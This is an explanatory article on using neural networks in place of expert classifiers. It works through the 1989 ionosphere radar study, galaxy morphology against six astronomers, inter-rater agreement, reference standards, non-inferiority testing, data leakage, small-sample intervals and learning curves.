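# Neural networks in place of expert classifiers, and how they fail when the data change

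## What it means for a network to replace an expert's classification

Many fields depend on people who sort things by eye or ear. Astronomers sort galaxies by shape, eye doctors grade photographs of the retina, and examiners mark written answers. The work is slow, and there are often far more items than the few qualified people can classify. A neural network is a computer program that uses many adjustable weights to turn a list of numbers into an answer. A training procedure sets the weights from examples, so nobody has to write down rules. If a specialist has already classified the examples, the network can often classify new items much as the specialist would.

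An expert label is the class that a specialist assigns to an item. A network replaces the expert's classification when its output decides what happens to a new item without a new expert label. The network still depends on experts because it learns from their earlier labels. These labels usually also serve as the reference standard, meaning the labels treated as correct when someone tests the network.

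An early study of radar echoes is small enough to follow number by number, and it contains most of the ideas needed to understand the subject.

### The echoes of Goose Bay

*Classification of Radar Returns from the Ionosphere Using Neural Networks* (Sigillito, Wing and colleagues, 1989) addressed a classification task at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The laboratory's space physicists used a radar at Goose Bay, Labrador, to study the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper part of the atmosphere. The radar sent up patterns of pulses, and free electrons at heights of 100 to 500 km scattered some of the signal back. The shift in the returned signal's phase gave the speed of whatever had scattered it.

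The radar produced 25 echoes every five seconds, all year round, or 432,000 a day. Someone had to remove the bad ones, partly by hand, before physicists could use the data. A good echo has a well-defined shape, which is evidence of some structure in the ionosphere. An echo can be bad for several unrelated reasons: the signal met no structure and passed through, it came back from too many structures at once and cancelled itself out, the atmosphere absorbed it, or another transmitter interfered. Bad echoes therefore vary more than good ones, which affects the results.

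The network received each echo as 34 numbers. The radar's software compares the received signal with a delayed copy of itself at 17 delays, starting at zero, and each comparison yields a complex number with a real and an imaginary part. The imaginary part is always zero at a delay of zero, so one of the 34 numbers carries no information. The data repository KEEL deletes it from its copy of the data. Sigillito and his co-authors scaled every input to lie between −1 and 1.

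### From 34 numbers to one answer

The network has three layers. The input layer passes on the 34 numbers unchanged. Each unit in the next layer, the hidden layer, multiplies each input by a separate weight and adds up the products. It then applies the sigmoid function, f(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), to the sum *a*, which gives a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 3 gives about 0.95, and a sum of −3 gives about 0.05. A single output unit does the same with the results of the hidden units. If the output is 0.5 or more, the network classifies the echo as good, otherwise as bad.

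A network without a hidden layer is called a perceptron. It multiplies each input by a single weight and adds the results, so a high value at a given delay always pushes the answer the same way, whatever the other values are. That probably suits these echoes badly. When the target moves at a steady speed, the phase advances in proportion to the delay, so the value at any one delay can be high or low in a good echo, depending on the speed. A good echo is distinguished by how its values relate to each other, and hidden units can respond to such combinations.

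The weights start at random values and the training procedure, back-propagation, improves them step by step. Sigillito, in *Associative Memories and Feedforward Networks*, a companion article in the same journal issue, gives the equations. For one echo they work like this:

1. The network computes its output *o*, and the procedure compares it with the target *T*, which is 1 for a good echo and 0 for a bad one. The error is ½(T − o)².
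2. The procedure computes a correction signal for the output unit, δ = (T − o) × o × (1 − o). The factor o(1 − o) is the slope of the sigmoid. With a target of 1 and an output of 0.6, δ is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096.
3. Each weight between a hidden unit and the output changes by η × δ × (that hidden unit's result), where η, the learning rate, is a constant below 1.
4. Each hidden unit receives a share of δ in proportion to the weight that links it to the output, again times the slope of its own sigmoid. The weights between the inputs and that unit then change by the same rule. This backward step gives the procedure its name.
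5. A momentum term adds a fraction of the previous change to the present one, which damps oscillation.

The procedure repeats this for every training echo over many rounds. In the radar study, the networks classified 38% to 58% of the training echoes correctly at the start and more than 80% after 25 rounds, and they had nearly reached their final accuracy after 100.

A network with five hidden units has 34 × 5 weights into the hidden layer and 5 out of it, 175 in all, or 181 if every computing unit also has an adjustable threshold. The training set held 200 echoes. With fifteen hidden units, the largest size in the study, the network has 525 weights, more than two per example. A network with that many weights may fit its examples almost perfectly without having learned anything that holds for other echoes, so its score on the training set is weak evidence that it can classify new ones. The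 score that matters is the one on a test set, a collection of labelled items not used in training.

The expert contributes comparatively little. *A Neural-Network-Based System for Monitoring the Aurora* (Newell, Wing and colleagues, 1990) describes a related network from the same laboratory, which sorted satellite measurements of the particles that cause the northern lights. Newell and colleagues reported that the scientist supplied 50 to 100 examples of each class. They considered this the method's main advantage, because a system of explicit rules would have taken much more work to develop and justify.

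### The design and the scores

For the radar network, the training set had 101 good and 99 bad echoes, and the test set had 123 good and 27 bad. Simon Wing, an expert in this task and one of the four authors, labelled all of them. The training set was deliberately split almost evenly, although good echoes were much more common than bad ones in the radar's data. Sigillito and colleagues tried a perceptron with a sigmoid at its output, a linear perceptron, which amounts to an ordinary regression, and networks with 3, 5, 8, 10 and 15 hidden units. They trained ten networks of each size from different random starting weights.

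| Network | Training set correct | Test set correct | Good echoes correct (of 123) | Bad echoes correct (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer, linear | 87.5% | 90.67% | 118 | 18 |
| No hidden layer, sigmoid | 94.5% | 92% | 121 | 17 |
| Hidden layer, worst runs | 99.5–100% | 94% | 123 | 18 |
| Hidden layer, best runs | 99.5–100% | 98% | 123 | 24 |

On average, the networks with a hidden layer classified more than 96% of the test echoes correctly, and even the worst of them matched the better perceptron overall. The best and worst runs both got every good echo right and differed by only six bad echoes, the varied class that gave the networks trouble.

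The data are still in public use as the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Ionosphere* (1988), which holds 351 echoes, one more than the article's two sets combined. The accompanying notes from Johns Hopkins University (1989) list 24 bad test echoes, but the article's percentages are consistent only with 27. The 24 may be the number of bad echoes that the best networks classified correctly, written there by mistake. The notes also report that David Aha, a computer scientist, ran three other learning methods on the data. The simplest, which gives a new echo the label of the most similar old one, reached 92.1%. A decision-tree program called C4 reached 94.0%, and IB3, a refinement of the similarity method, reached 96.7%, about as good as the average network. Much of the success seems to come from the expert's labels and the choice of the 34 numbers, and less from the network itself.

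### What the scores measure

The share of correct answers combines sensitivity and specificity, which are better considered separately. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that the network classifies as positive; here "positive" means good, and the best networks had a sensitivity of 100%. Specificity is the share of truly negative items that it classifies as negative, in this case 24 of 27, or 88.9%. Sensitivity is calculated from only the positive cases and specificity from only the negative ones (*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, 2024). If only the ratio between the classes changes, both therefore stay the same, but the overall share of correct answers generally changes.

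Both also depend on the threshold. Raising it above 0.5 would let fewer bad echoes through but reject more good ones. Sigillito's team plotted sensitivity against the false alarm rate for all thresholds. The usual summary of such a curve is the area under it, the AUC, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher output than a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC is 0.5 for a network that cannot tell the classes apart and 1 for a perfect one.

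A network may rank echoes well and still give misleading numbers. The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a 2024 guideline for reports on medical prediction models, defines calibration as the agreement between a model's estimated values and the observed outcomes. If a network is well calibrated, about 90% of the echoes with an output near 0.9 should be good. A network trained on an even mix of good and bad echoes will tend to underestimate the chance that an echo is good in a stream where four in five are. This may do little harm if the network is only used to sort echoes, but it matters when somebody reads the output as a probability, for instance to decide which echoes a person should look at again.

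### What the 98% leaves open

The radar study achieved its aim of showing that networks could be a real aid in automating the task. For somebody who wants to hand the work over to a network, it leaves four questions open: how the 98% came about, what to compare it with, whose judgement it reflects and where it holds.

The 98% is the best result among many runs, selected by its score on the test set. The average of just over 96% is a fairer guide, because a laboratory that installs one network gets one set of random starting weights. If the laboratory instead chooses among several networks by their test scores, the test set becomes part of the training, which is why the *TRIPOD+AI statement* asks for test data distinct from the data used to train and tune the model. The best specificity is also based on only 27 cases, and 24 correct out of 27 is compatible with a true value from about 72%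 to 96% (95% Wilson interval).

The 98% accuracy should be compared with the 82% that a program would score on this test set by answering "good" every time, which would find no bad echoes at all. The sigmoid perceptron scored 92%, but it passed 10 of the 27 bad echoes as good, and its job was to remove them. If the full stream had the same mix as the test set, the radar would produce nearly 78,000 bad echoes a day. The best network would pass about 8,600 of them as good, and the worst runs would pass about 26,000. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the physicists do with the data afterwards.

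The score measures only agreement with Simon Wing. A second physicist would probably have disagreed with him on some of the 150 echoes, and the best network's three errors might be among those. The aurora project had the same difficulty. Newell and colleagues reported stretches of data where it was hard for a human or a machine to draw a defensible boundary between two regions. With only one labeller, it is impossible to tell a network's mistake from a doubtful label, or to know how well a competent colleague would have scored.

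Finally, all the echoes came from one radar. The training setting is the place, period, instrument and population that supplied the training examples. An internal test uses unseen items from that setting, and an external test uses items from another. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of models for gallbladder surgery, classifies a random split of one source population as an internal test, even though some researchers call it external. By that rule, the radar study has no external test.

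The gap matters because of distribution shift, which is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and labels in the training setting and the one in the target setting, where the network is to work. The mix of inputs, the share of each class, or the label that belongs to a given input can change. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) writes the general condition as p_train ≠ p_test and notes that performance may suffer under it. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) states that no meaningful prediction of the new labels is possible without some assumption about how the two distributions differ. An internal test cannot supply that assumption, because its training and test sets come from the same source.

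Radars of this type do differ from site to site. Berngardt and Lavygin (2025), in *Self-learning signal classifier for decameter coherent scatter radars*, trained a network of about the same simplicity, with 2,669 coefficients, on data from twelve radars, using one year of low and one year of high solar activity for each. Their labels came from a clustering program, which groups similar signals without an expert, and the researchers interpreted the groups afterwards, so the task is not quite the one from 1989. Of the 37 classes in the final network, the two Antarctic radars observed mainly seven. They recorded no echoes from the ground, which the researchers attributed to the surrounding ice. A network for the years of high solar activity also needed more hidden units to separate the classes, 56 against 46 for the quiet years.

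The Goose Bay network was never exposed to such changes. Newell and colleagues wrote in 1990 that nobody had adopted it for practical use. Wing, Greenwald and colleagues republished the same results in 2003, in *Neural networks for automated classification of ionospheric irregularities*, and were still suggesting possible uses for such networks. The aurora network did go into routine use, on the complete record of one satellite and a growing record from another. Its builders compared its output with their own identifications on more than 100 passes over the polar regions and found it almost always basically right in the clear cases. It was least reliable when the particle patterns were most unusual, and the builders noted that these periods were the most likely to interest space researchers.

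## Measuring how far experts agree, and testing the network against them

In the early 1990s a group of astronomers used a neural network to classify about 5,200 galaxies from a published catalogue. Its answers typically differed from the catalogue's by 2.1 units on a scale of galaxy shapes that runs from −6 to 11. The group could not tell whether this was a good result. If two experienced astronomers looking at the same picture usually differed by 2 units, the network had done about as well as anyone could ask, but if they differed by half a unit, it had done poorly. Lahav, Naim and colleagues explained in *Galaxies, Human Eyes and Artificial Neural Networks*, published in 1995, that there was no measure of the disagreement among experts to compare the error with, and they set out to provide one.

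### Six astronomers and 831 galaxies

The T-type scale turns the traditional classes of galaxy into numbers. Ellipticals, which are smooth and have no disc, are at −5. Lenticulars, which have a disc but no spiral arms, are around −2. Spirals run from 1 upwards as their arms become looser, and irregular galaxies are at 10. The scale reduces a richer, three-dimensional scheme to one number, but Ball (2018) explains in *Morphological Classification of Galaxies Using Artificial Neural Networks* that it was used because no other system was familiar to many independent experts.

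Lahav's team selected 831 fairly large galaxies from photographic plates taken with a telescope in Australia and scanned their images. Six specialists classified the same images independently: Ronald Buta, Harold Corwin, Gérard de Vaucouleurs, Alan Dressler, John Huchra and Sidney van den Bergh. Five worked from laser prints. Van den Bergh used a computer screen and his own system, so his classifications had to be converted to T-types.

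All six experts gave exactly the same type to only 8 of the 831 galaxies, less than 1%. This slightly overstates the disagreement, because de Vaucouleurs and van den Bergh declined to classify many saturated or poor images. According to a companion paper, *A Comparative Study of Morphological Classifications of APM Galaxies*, only 354 galaxies received a type from all six, and 8 is about 2% of those. The galaxy NGC 3962 got −5 from two experts, −3 from two others, and −1 and 0 from the remaining two, a range from a plain elliptical to the edge of the spirals.

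To put a number on the disagreement, the team computed the root-mean-square (rms) difference for each pair of experts *a* and *b*. They took the difference between the two types for every galaxy that both had classified, squared it, averaged the squares and took the square root:

σ_ab = √[ (1/N) × Σ (T_a − T_b)² ]

Squaring gives large disagreements extra weight. Differences of 0, 1, 1 and 4 types have an average of 1.5 but an rms of √(18/4), or about 2.1. Lahav (1996) points out in *Artificial Neural Networks as a Tool for Galaxy Classification* that training minimises the same expression, with the network in place of the second expert.

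The rms difference between pairs of experts averaged 1.8 types. It was smallest for Buta and Corwin, at 1.3, and largest for Dressler and Huchra, at 2.1. Astronomers from the same school agreed better than others, which suggests that shared training reduces the scatter. The average difference fell to 1.6 for the 354 galaxies that every expert classified, so some of the disagreement came from images that the most experienced observers would rather not have classified. The choice of images also mattered, since the six experts differed by 2.2 types on average from a standard catalogue based on other plates.

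### The network as a seventh astronomer

The network received 13 numbers that a program had measured on each image, such as the galaxy's ellipticity, the concentration of its light, and the strength of its arms. It had five hidden units and one output, a layout astronomers write as 13:5:1, and the output gave the type as a continuous number. A version with 13 hidden units did about as well.

The team trained separate networks on each expert's labels, using four-fold cross-validation. They divided the galaxies into quarters, trained on three and tested on the fourth, and repeated this until each quarter had been the test set once. Every galaxy was therefore tested with a network that had not been trained on it, and every label was still used for training, which matters with only 831 galaxies. For each split, the team trained ten networks from different random starting weights, making 40 runs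 per expert. Changing the starting weights typically changed the answers by only 0.1 to 0.3 types, so it explains little of the error.

The last column of the table gives the rms difference between the networks and the expert who supplied their labels. The two columns before it are calculated from the published differences for the fifteen pairs of experts.

| Expert | Galaxies classified | Average difference from the five colleagues | Largest difference from a colleague | Difference from the network |
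|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buta | 764 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Corwin | 812 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| de Vaucouleurs | 473 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Dressler | 814 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Huchra | 824 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| van den Bergh | 549 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

When Lahav and colleagues trained and tested networks on the average of the experts' types, the difference fell to 1.8, the same as the average difference between two experts. They concluded that a network can replicate an expert's classification as well as a colleague or student can.

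That seems slightly too generous. Each network differed from its expert by more than the average colleague did, and in five of the six cases by more than any colleague did, even though it had learned from that expert's own labels. The gaps are small, and Lahav wrote "almost to the same degree" in his 1996 review.

The network's difference of 1.8 types from the experts' average also needs a different comparison, because an average of six opinions contains less random error than a single opinion and is easier to come close to. If each expert's errors are independent of the others', which the team used as a rough working assumption, then σ_ab² = σ_a² + σ_b², and two equally good experts who differ by 1.8 each have an error of 1.8/√2, or about 1.3. (*A Comprehensive Examination of the Optical Morphologies of 719 Isolated Galaxies* (2019) reports a similar figure, 1.1, and describes it as good.)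 An expert compared with the average of the other five would then differ from it by √(1.3² + 1.3²/5), or about 1.4 types. The network's 1.8 should be compared with this 1.4, so the network was usable but probably noisier than the experts it had learned from.

A single average also hides where the errors are. About 9% of the galaxies ended up three or more types away from the experts' average, most of them very late types and irregulars. Naim, Lahav and colleagues (1995), in *Automated Morphological Classification of APM Galaxies by Supervised Artificial Neural Networks*, report that the network never assigned types −5, 9 or 10. It therefore could not have been used to find type 10 irregulars. It did best on types 3 to 5, which were the most common. A network that minimises squared error would be expected to behave this way, because an intermediate type gives the smallest expected error when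 the evidence is weak.

### Agreement beyond chance

An rms difference makes sense only if the classes have an order and a spacing. For unordered classes, the obvious measure is the share of items on which two people agree, but that share can be high simply because most items belong to one class. If 95% of retinal photographs show healthy eyes, two doctors who call nearly every photograph healthy will agree on nearly all of them.

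Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is defined as κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected if the two people had assigned their labels independently, each with their usual frequencies. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here is an invented example with 100 photographs:

| | Doctor B: diseased | Doctor B: healthy | Total |
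|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: diseased | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Doctor A: healthy | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The doctors agree on 15 + 70 = 85 photographs, so p_o is 0.85. They would both say "diseased" by chance in 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of cases and both say "healthy" by chance in 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%, so p_e is 0.65. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.57, which means the doctors achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

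The same arithmetic can compare a network with an expert. In *Neural computation as a tool for galaxy classification*, another companion paper, a network sorted 3,517 test galaxies into an early class (ellipticals and lenticulars) and a late class (the rest). It agreed with the catalogue on 681 of 898 early galaxies and 2,471 of 2,619 late ones. That is 90% agreement, but a kappa of only 0.72, because late galaxies are so common. Most of the disagreements were over lenticulars, where the network matched the catalogue 66% of the time, compared with 94% for ellipticals.

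Kappa depends on the mix of classes. If the two doctors agreed on 40 diseased and 45 healthy photographs, and disagreed on 15 as before, they would still agree on 85%, but kappa would rise to 0.70. A kappa from a specialist clinic, where half the patients are ill, therefore does not carry over to a screening programme. Ordinary kappa also counts all disagreements equally, however small. Weighted versions give partial credit when two labels are close, and a related coefficient, Krippendorff's alpha, can handle more than two labellers and missing labels.

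### Whose answer counts as right

Agreement statistics measure how much experts differ. Testing a network also requires a reference standard, and the choice of standard limits what the test can show.

The easiest reference standard to obtain is one expert's labels, as in the radar study. A network that copied that expert exactly, mistakes included, would get the highest possible score, so the test cannot show that a network is better than the expert. It can still show that the network matches the expert more closely than some other person does. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend this comparison for projects with only one expert, where the realistic alternative to a machine is a less qualified person. They warn that the comparison can be abused, because a network can easily look good next to poorly chosen non-experts.

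A majority vote among several experts removes some individual mistakes. A network trained on the vote can do better than any single member of the panel, but not better than the panel as a whole, and a mistake that most members share is still treated as correct. A vote also discards the information that the experts were divided, which affects calibration. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, adjusted the stated probabilities of nine networks to fit single "correct" labels, then compared them with the spread of human answers. All nine matched the spread less well than networks adjusted to the spread itself. The difference was tiny for photographs of everyday objects, on which people mostly agree, and about 28 times larger for judgements about the meaning of sentences. The paper is a single-author preprint that tested fairly small models, but the mechanism is clear. When experts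 are evenly split between two answers, a network that is 95% sure of one does not reflect their disagreement.

In adjudication, experts who disagree discuss the item, or a senior colleague decides, often with more time and information than anyone has in routine work. This usually gives a better reference standard than a vote. A test against this standard can show that the network does better than experts working alone at normal speed, but not that it does better than the adjudicators. The adjudicators should not see the network's answer before they decide, because it may bias the reference standard towards the network.

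The fourth option is a later physical outcome, such as a biopsy after a suspicious scan. Only this option can show that a network outperforms the best experts, because the reference standard is no longer someone's opinion of the same image. But doctors take biopsies mainly from patients who already look ill, so the cases with known outcomes are not typical of all cases. The disease may also have changed between the scan and the biopsy. Some classifications have no such outcome. A galaxy's T-type, for example, is a convention, so no later observation will reveal the true one. The closest substitute would be to test whether the network's types or the experts' types better predict a physical property that correlates with type, such as the mass of hydrogen gas.

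The most common objection to using these networks is that a network trained on experts' labels will copy the experts' errors. It will copy systematic errors. If every radiologist in a hospital overlooks a certain kind of fracture, the network learns to overlook it too, and a test against the same radiologists' labels counts the omission as correct. But random errors are unrelated to the input, so a network with enough examples tends to average them out and can end up more consistent than the experts who labeled its training data.

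For several large public collections of chest X-rays, programs extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, print a report that finds nothing to suggest pneumonia but that the program labeled as pneumonia. When two radiologists checked a sample of images from two of these collections, they disagreed with many of the labels. A network can reproduce such errors and still score well if the test labels come from the same program.

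Sometimes a network can learn from outcomes, such as biopsy results, instead of expert opinions. It then has no expert errors to copy, and testing it against outcomes can show whether it is more accurate than the experts. Calderon and colleagues cite a comparison in which language models correctly predicted the results of neuroscience experiments in 81.4% of cases, and human experts in 63.4%. Testing the models against the experts' own predictions could not have shown that the models were more accurate. Where outcomes do not exist, the most that anyone can claim for the network is that it is as good as the experts.

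### Testing whether a network is as good as an expert

People often support that claim by pointing out that a test showed no statistically significant difference between the network and the experts. This is weak evidence, because a small enough test will almost never show a significant difference, however bad the network is.

A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the network is not unacceptably worse than an expert. The largest acceptable shortfall, called the margin, is set before the test, and the network passes only if the data rule out a larger one. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points and the network scores 2 points below the experts. If the 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to 0, the network passes. If it runs from −7 to 3, the network fails, because a shortfall of more than 5 points remains possible.

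The comparison must also treat the network and the experts alike. In a panel of three, an expert whose own vote counts towards the majority is marked wrong only when both colleagues agree on a different answer. The network has no vote, so it lacks this advantage. The solution is to leave out one expert at a time and compare both the network and that expert with the remaining two.

The alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues combines the two ideas. They devised it for language models that label text in place of people, but since it uses only the labels, it works for any classifier. It needs at least three experts and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled. The steps are:

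1. Set one expert aside. For each item, work out what share of the remaining experts gave the same label as the network, and what share gave the same label as the absent expert.
2. Let ρ_f be the fraction of items on which the network's share is at least as high as the expert's, and ρ_h the fraction on which the expert's share is at least as high as the network's. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether ρ_f is greater than ρ_h − ε, using a paired t-test on the item-by-item differences. The margin ε allows for the fact that the network is cheaper.
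4. Repeat this for every expert. Several tests give several chances of a false win, so apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which demands smaller p-values and keeps the expected share of false wins at or below 5%.
5. Count the experts whom the network has beaten. If they make up at least half of the panel, the network passes.

In an invented case with 100 items, the network agrees better with the remaining experts on 12, the absent expert does on 18, and they tie on 70. This makes ρ_f 0.82 and ρ_h 0.88. The average difference is 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.055. With the margin of 0.2 that Calderon and colleagues recommend for experts, t = (0.06 − 0.2)/0.055, or about −2.6. The p-value is about 0.006, so the network wins. With the margin of 0.1 they recommend for casual online workers, t is about −0.7 and the network does not win.

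So the margin can decide the result, and here a network that did slightly worse than the expert still counts as having beaten them. In the experiments of Calderon and colleagues, nearly all models passed when the margin was above 0.3 and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. The margin is generous because experts are expensive, but they are often expensive because mistakes in their field have serious consequences, which is a reason for a smaller margin. Calderon and colleagues accept any value the user can justify, and they list the consequences of mistakes among the grounds. In medicine, at least, it seems wise to start from those consequences and to settle the margin before anyone sees the results.

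Ties cause another problem. In one collection of ratings, 89% of the items had the top score, so a program that always gave that score would tie on nearly all of them and pass. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving the rarer classes more weight. The test is also easier to pass when the human labellers are poor, so the researchers ask users to report how well the labellers agreed with one another.

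The t-tests need a fair number of items per person. In a project described in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people had judged only 10 pairs each, so the individual tests had almost no power and the researchers used the average of ρ_f over all the labellers instead. In *AltRA-Test*, a successor by an overlapping team, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by testing the panel as a whole. For each item they draw three human labels at random, replace one with the machine's, and measure how the panel's agreement changes, over many random samples of items. The margin is 10% of the human disagreement, so it is narrower on tasks where humans agree more. If the humans reach a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.6, the mixed panel must reach at least 0.56.

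Omar and colleagues could check their test on one collection of photographs whose true labels are known. They tried 45 combinations of model and instructions. Of the nine that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed the test. The other 36 all failed. In their simulations, a machine that answered at random could pass when the humans barely agreed, and they advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2. Below that level the labels are the problem, and choosing a different network will not solve it. A test of this kind also cannot detect a bias that the network shares with the human labellers.

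### Keeping the answers out of the training set

All these tests assume that the network has not already seen the test items or anything close to them. Leakage occurs when information about the test answers reaches the network during training. It usually happens by accident, when someone splits the items at random.

One of the public X-ray collections that Rafferty and Rajan describe holds 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations, and many examinations have more than one image. The labels come from the written report and apply to the whole examination. A random split of the images would put images from the same examination, with the same label, in both the training set and the test set. The network could then score well by recognising the patient's ribs or pacemaker. All images of one patient should therefore go into the same set.

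The same reasoning applies wherever items come in clusters. Radar echoes recorded seconds apart resemble each other, so all the echoes from one day should go into either the training set or the test set. Galaxies on the same photographic plate share its exposure and defects, so holding out entire plates is a harder test than holding out single galaxies. Near-duplicates, such as a cropped copy of an image or a second scan of the same answer sheet, also have to stay together, and they should be searched for before the split because they are hard to notice afterwards. Splitting by hospital or observatory goes further and provides an external test.

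People also leak information when they choose among networks by their test scores. Suppose ten networks each have a true accuracy of 96% and make their errors independently on 150 test items. The best of the ten will score about 98% on average, by luck. This difference of two percentage points is roughly the gap between the average and the best network in the 1989 radar study. Real networks tend to fail on the same difficult items, so luck probably explains less of the gap than this suggests, but the test scores alone are not enough to tell how much.

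The usual precaution is to divide the data into three parts. Developers train the network on the training set, use the validation set to choose the number of hidden units, the threshold and all other settings, and use the test set only once, after those choices are final. When there are few labels, cross-validation can replace the validation set, but the scores used to make the choices are then too optimistic to report as the final result.

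### How much a small test can tell

Even a clean test gives only an estimate. The best radar network recognised 24 of 27 bad echoes, a specificity of 88.9%. The textbook 95% interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), runs from 77% to 101%, and the impossible upper end shows that the formula is unsuitable for small samples with high scores. Wilson's interval behaves better. With z = 1.96, p = 0.889 and n = 27:

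- The centre is (p + z²/2n)/(1 + z²/n) = (0.889 + 0.071)/1.142 = 0.840.
- The half-width is z/(1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) = 1.716 × 0.0705 = 0.121.

The interval for specificity therefore runs from about 72% to 96%. At the lower end, the network would accept more than a quarter of the bad echoes, and at the upper end about one in 25. The network classified all 123 good echoes correctly, but its true sensitivity could still be only 97%. Estimating a specificity near 89% to within 5 percentage points would take about 150 bad echoes. If 18% of echoes are bad, as in the radar test set, experts would have to label about 840 echoes to find that many.

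The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Suppose the 27 items were three scans from each of nine patients, and the network's errors on scans of the same patient had a correlation of 0.5. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 2, so the 27 scans would count as only 13 or 14 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 63% to 97%.

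## Training the network when expert labels are few

Estimating specificity to within 5 percentage points can take 840 test labels, and many projects cannot obtain that many for training and testing combined. *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets* (Gorman and Sejnowski, 1988) describes a network, developed with 208 labeled echoes, that distinguished the sonar echoes of a metal cylinder from those of a similarly shaped rock.

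The network received each echo as 60 numbers giving the energy in different frequency bands. Gorman and Sejnowski trained it on 104 echoes and tested it on the other 104. It classified an average of 73.1% of the test echoes correctly without a hidden layer and 90.4% with 12 hidden units. Three trained human listeners judged 100 echoes each and scored between 88% and 97%. The researchers knew which object had produced each echo, so the network could in principle have beaten the listeners. But the listeners heard the sound itself, which contains more information than the 60 numbers.

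In an earlier experiment in the same study, Gorman and Sejnowski divided the echoes at random, trained on 192 and tested on the other 16, and rotated the sets until they had tested every echo. The best networks averaged 84.7%, lower than with the 104/104 split, although they had nearly twice as many training examples. Some of the random splits had probably left the training set with few echoes from angles that appeared in the test set. For the 104/104 split, the researchers made sure that both halves covered all the angles. This also made the test easier, so better training examples do not explain the whole gain, but the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than their number.

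### What decides how many labels are enough

The rarest class usually determines how many items experts have to label. If a class makes up a share *s* of the items, experts have to label about k/s randomly chosen items to find *k* examples of it, so finding 50 examples of a 1% class requires about 5,000 labels. A scheme with many classes tends to have several rare ones.

One task in *Making Euclid VIS Imaging AI-Ready* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) was to use images from the Euclid space telescope to separate galaxies with spiral arms from similar galaxies without them. Only 3% had no arms, so a training set of 324 labels contained about ten armless galaxies. When a classifier trained on this set classified a galaxy as armless, it was right about one time in twenty.

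Even with the complete training pool, which held about 1,000 armless galaxies, the classifier scored about the same as a program that always answers "spiral". It worked from a fixed list of 384 numbers per galaxy, and those numbers probably did not separate the two classes well. The number of labels a classifier needs often depends most on how well its input separates the classes. *Effect of training-sample size and classification difficulty* compares three predictions from gene activity in breast tumours. The easiest was whether the tumour had oestrogen receptors, for which the AUC levelled off at 80 to 100 training samples. Predicting whether chemotherapy would clear the tumour was harder, and the AUC was still rising at 220 samples. For the same prediction in tumours without the receptors, the AUC was only about 0.63 and improved very little between 25 and 85 samples.

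Wrong labels also raise the number of labels needed. If an expert mislabels a fraction *q* of the items at random in a task with two equally common classes, labeled +1 and −1, the mistakes multiply the average signal by 1 − 2*q* and leave the scatter about the same. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so making up for the mistakes takes about 1/(1 − 2*q*)² times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many if 10% of the labels are wrong and 2.8 times as many if 20% are.

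### Extending a learning curve

Nobody can work out the required number of labels from these influences alone, but a project that already has some labels can estimate it from a learning curve, which plots the network's error against the number of training labels. The project holds back a test set, trains the network on random subsets of increasing size, and records the test error at each size. *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data* describes drawing ten subsets at each size and averaging the results, because a single small subset may be unusually good or bad.

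Most curves fall steeply and then flatten. *Predicting sample size required for classification performance* fits the first few points with an inverse power law, which for the error has the form

error(n) = a + b × n^(−c)

where *n* is the number of labels, *a* is the error that would remain with unlimited labels, *b* sets the scale, and *c* sets how fast the error falls.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives a simple reason for this shape. Suppose the items come in K equally common kinds, and the network classifies a kind correctly once its training set contains an example of it. After D labels, the share of items it still gets wrong is about e^(−D/K). With 100 kinds, this is 37% after 100 labels and less than 1% after 500. But most real collections have a few common kinds and many rare ones. The common kinds appear in the training set early, after which each new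 label is less likely to add a new kind, so the error falls as a power law instead.

In an invented example, a network has an error rate of 26% with 50 labels, 20% with 100 and 16% with 200. The first doubling removed 6 percentage points and the second removed 4. Under a power law, each doubling removes a fixed fraction of what the previous one removed. Here that fraction is two thirds, so the exponent *c* is log₂(1.5), or about 0.58. The next three doublings should remove 2.7, 1.8 and 1.2 points. All the gains after 200 labels add up to 8 points, so the limiting error *a* is 16 − 8 = 8%.

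| Training labels | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 26% | 20% | 16% | 13.3% | 11.6% | 10.4% |
| | measured | measured | measured | predicted | predicted | predicted |

For the error to reach 10%, the part above the floor has to fall from 8 percentage points to 2. That takes 3.4 doublings of the number of labels, or about 2,100 labels.

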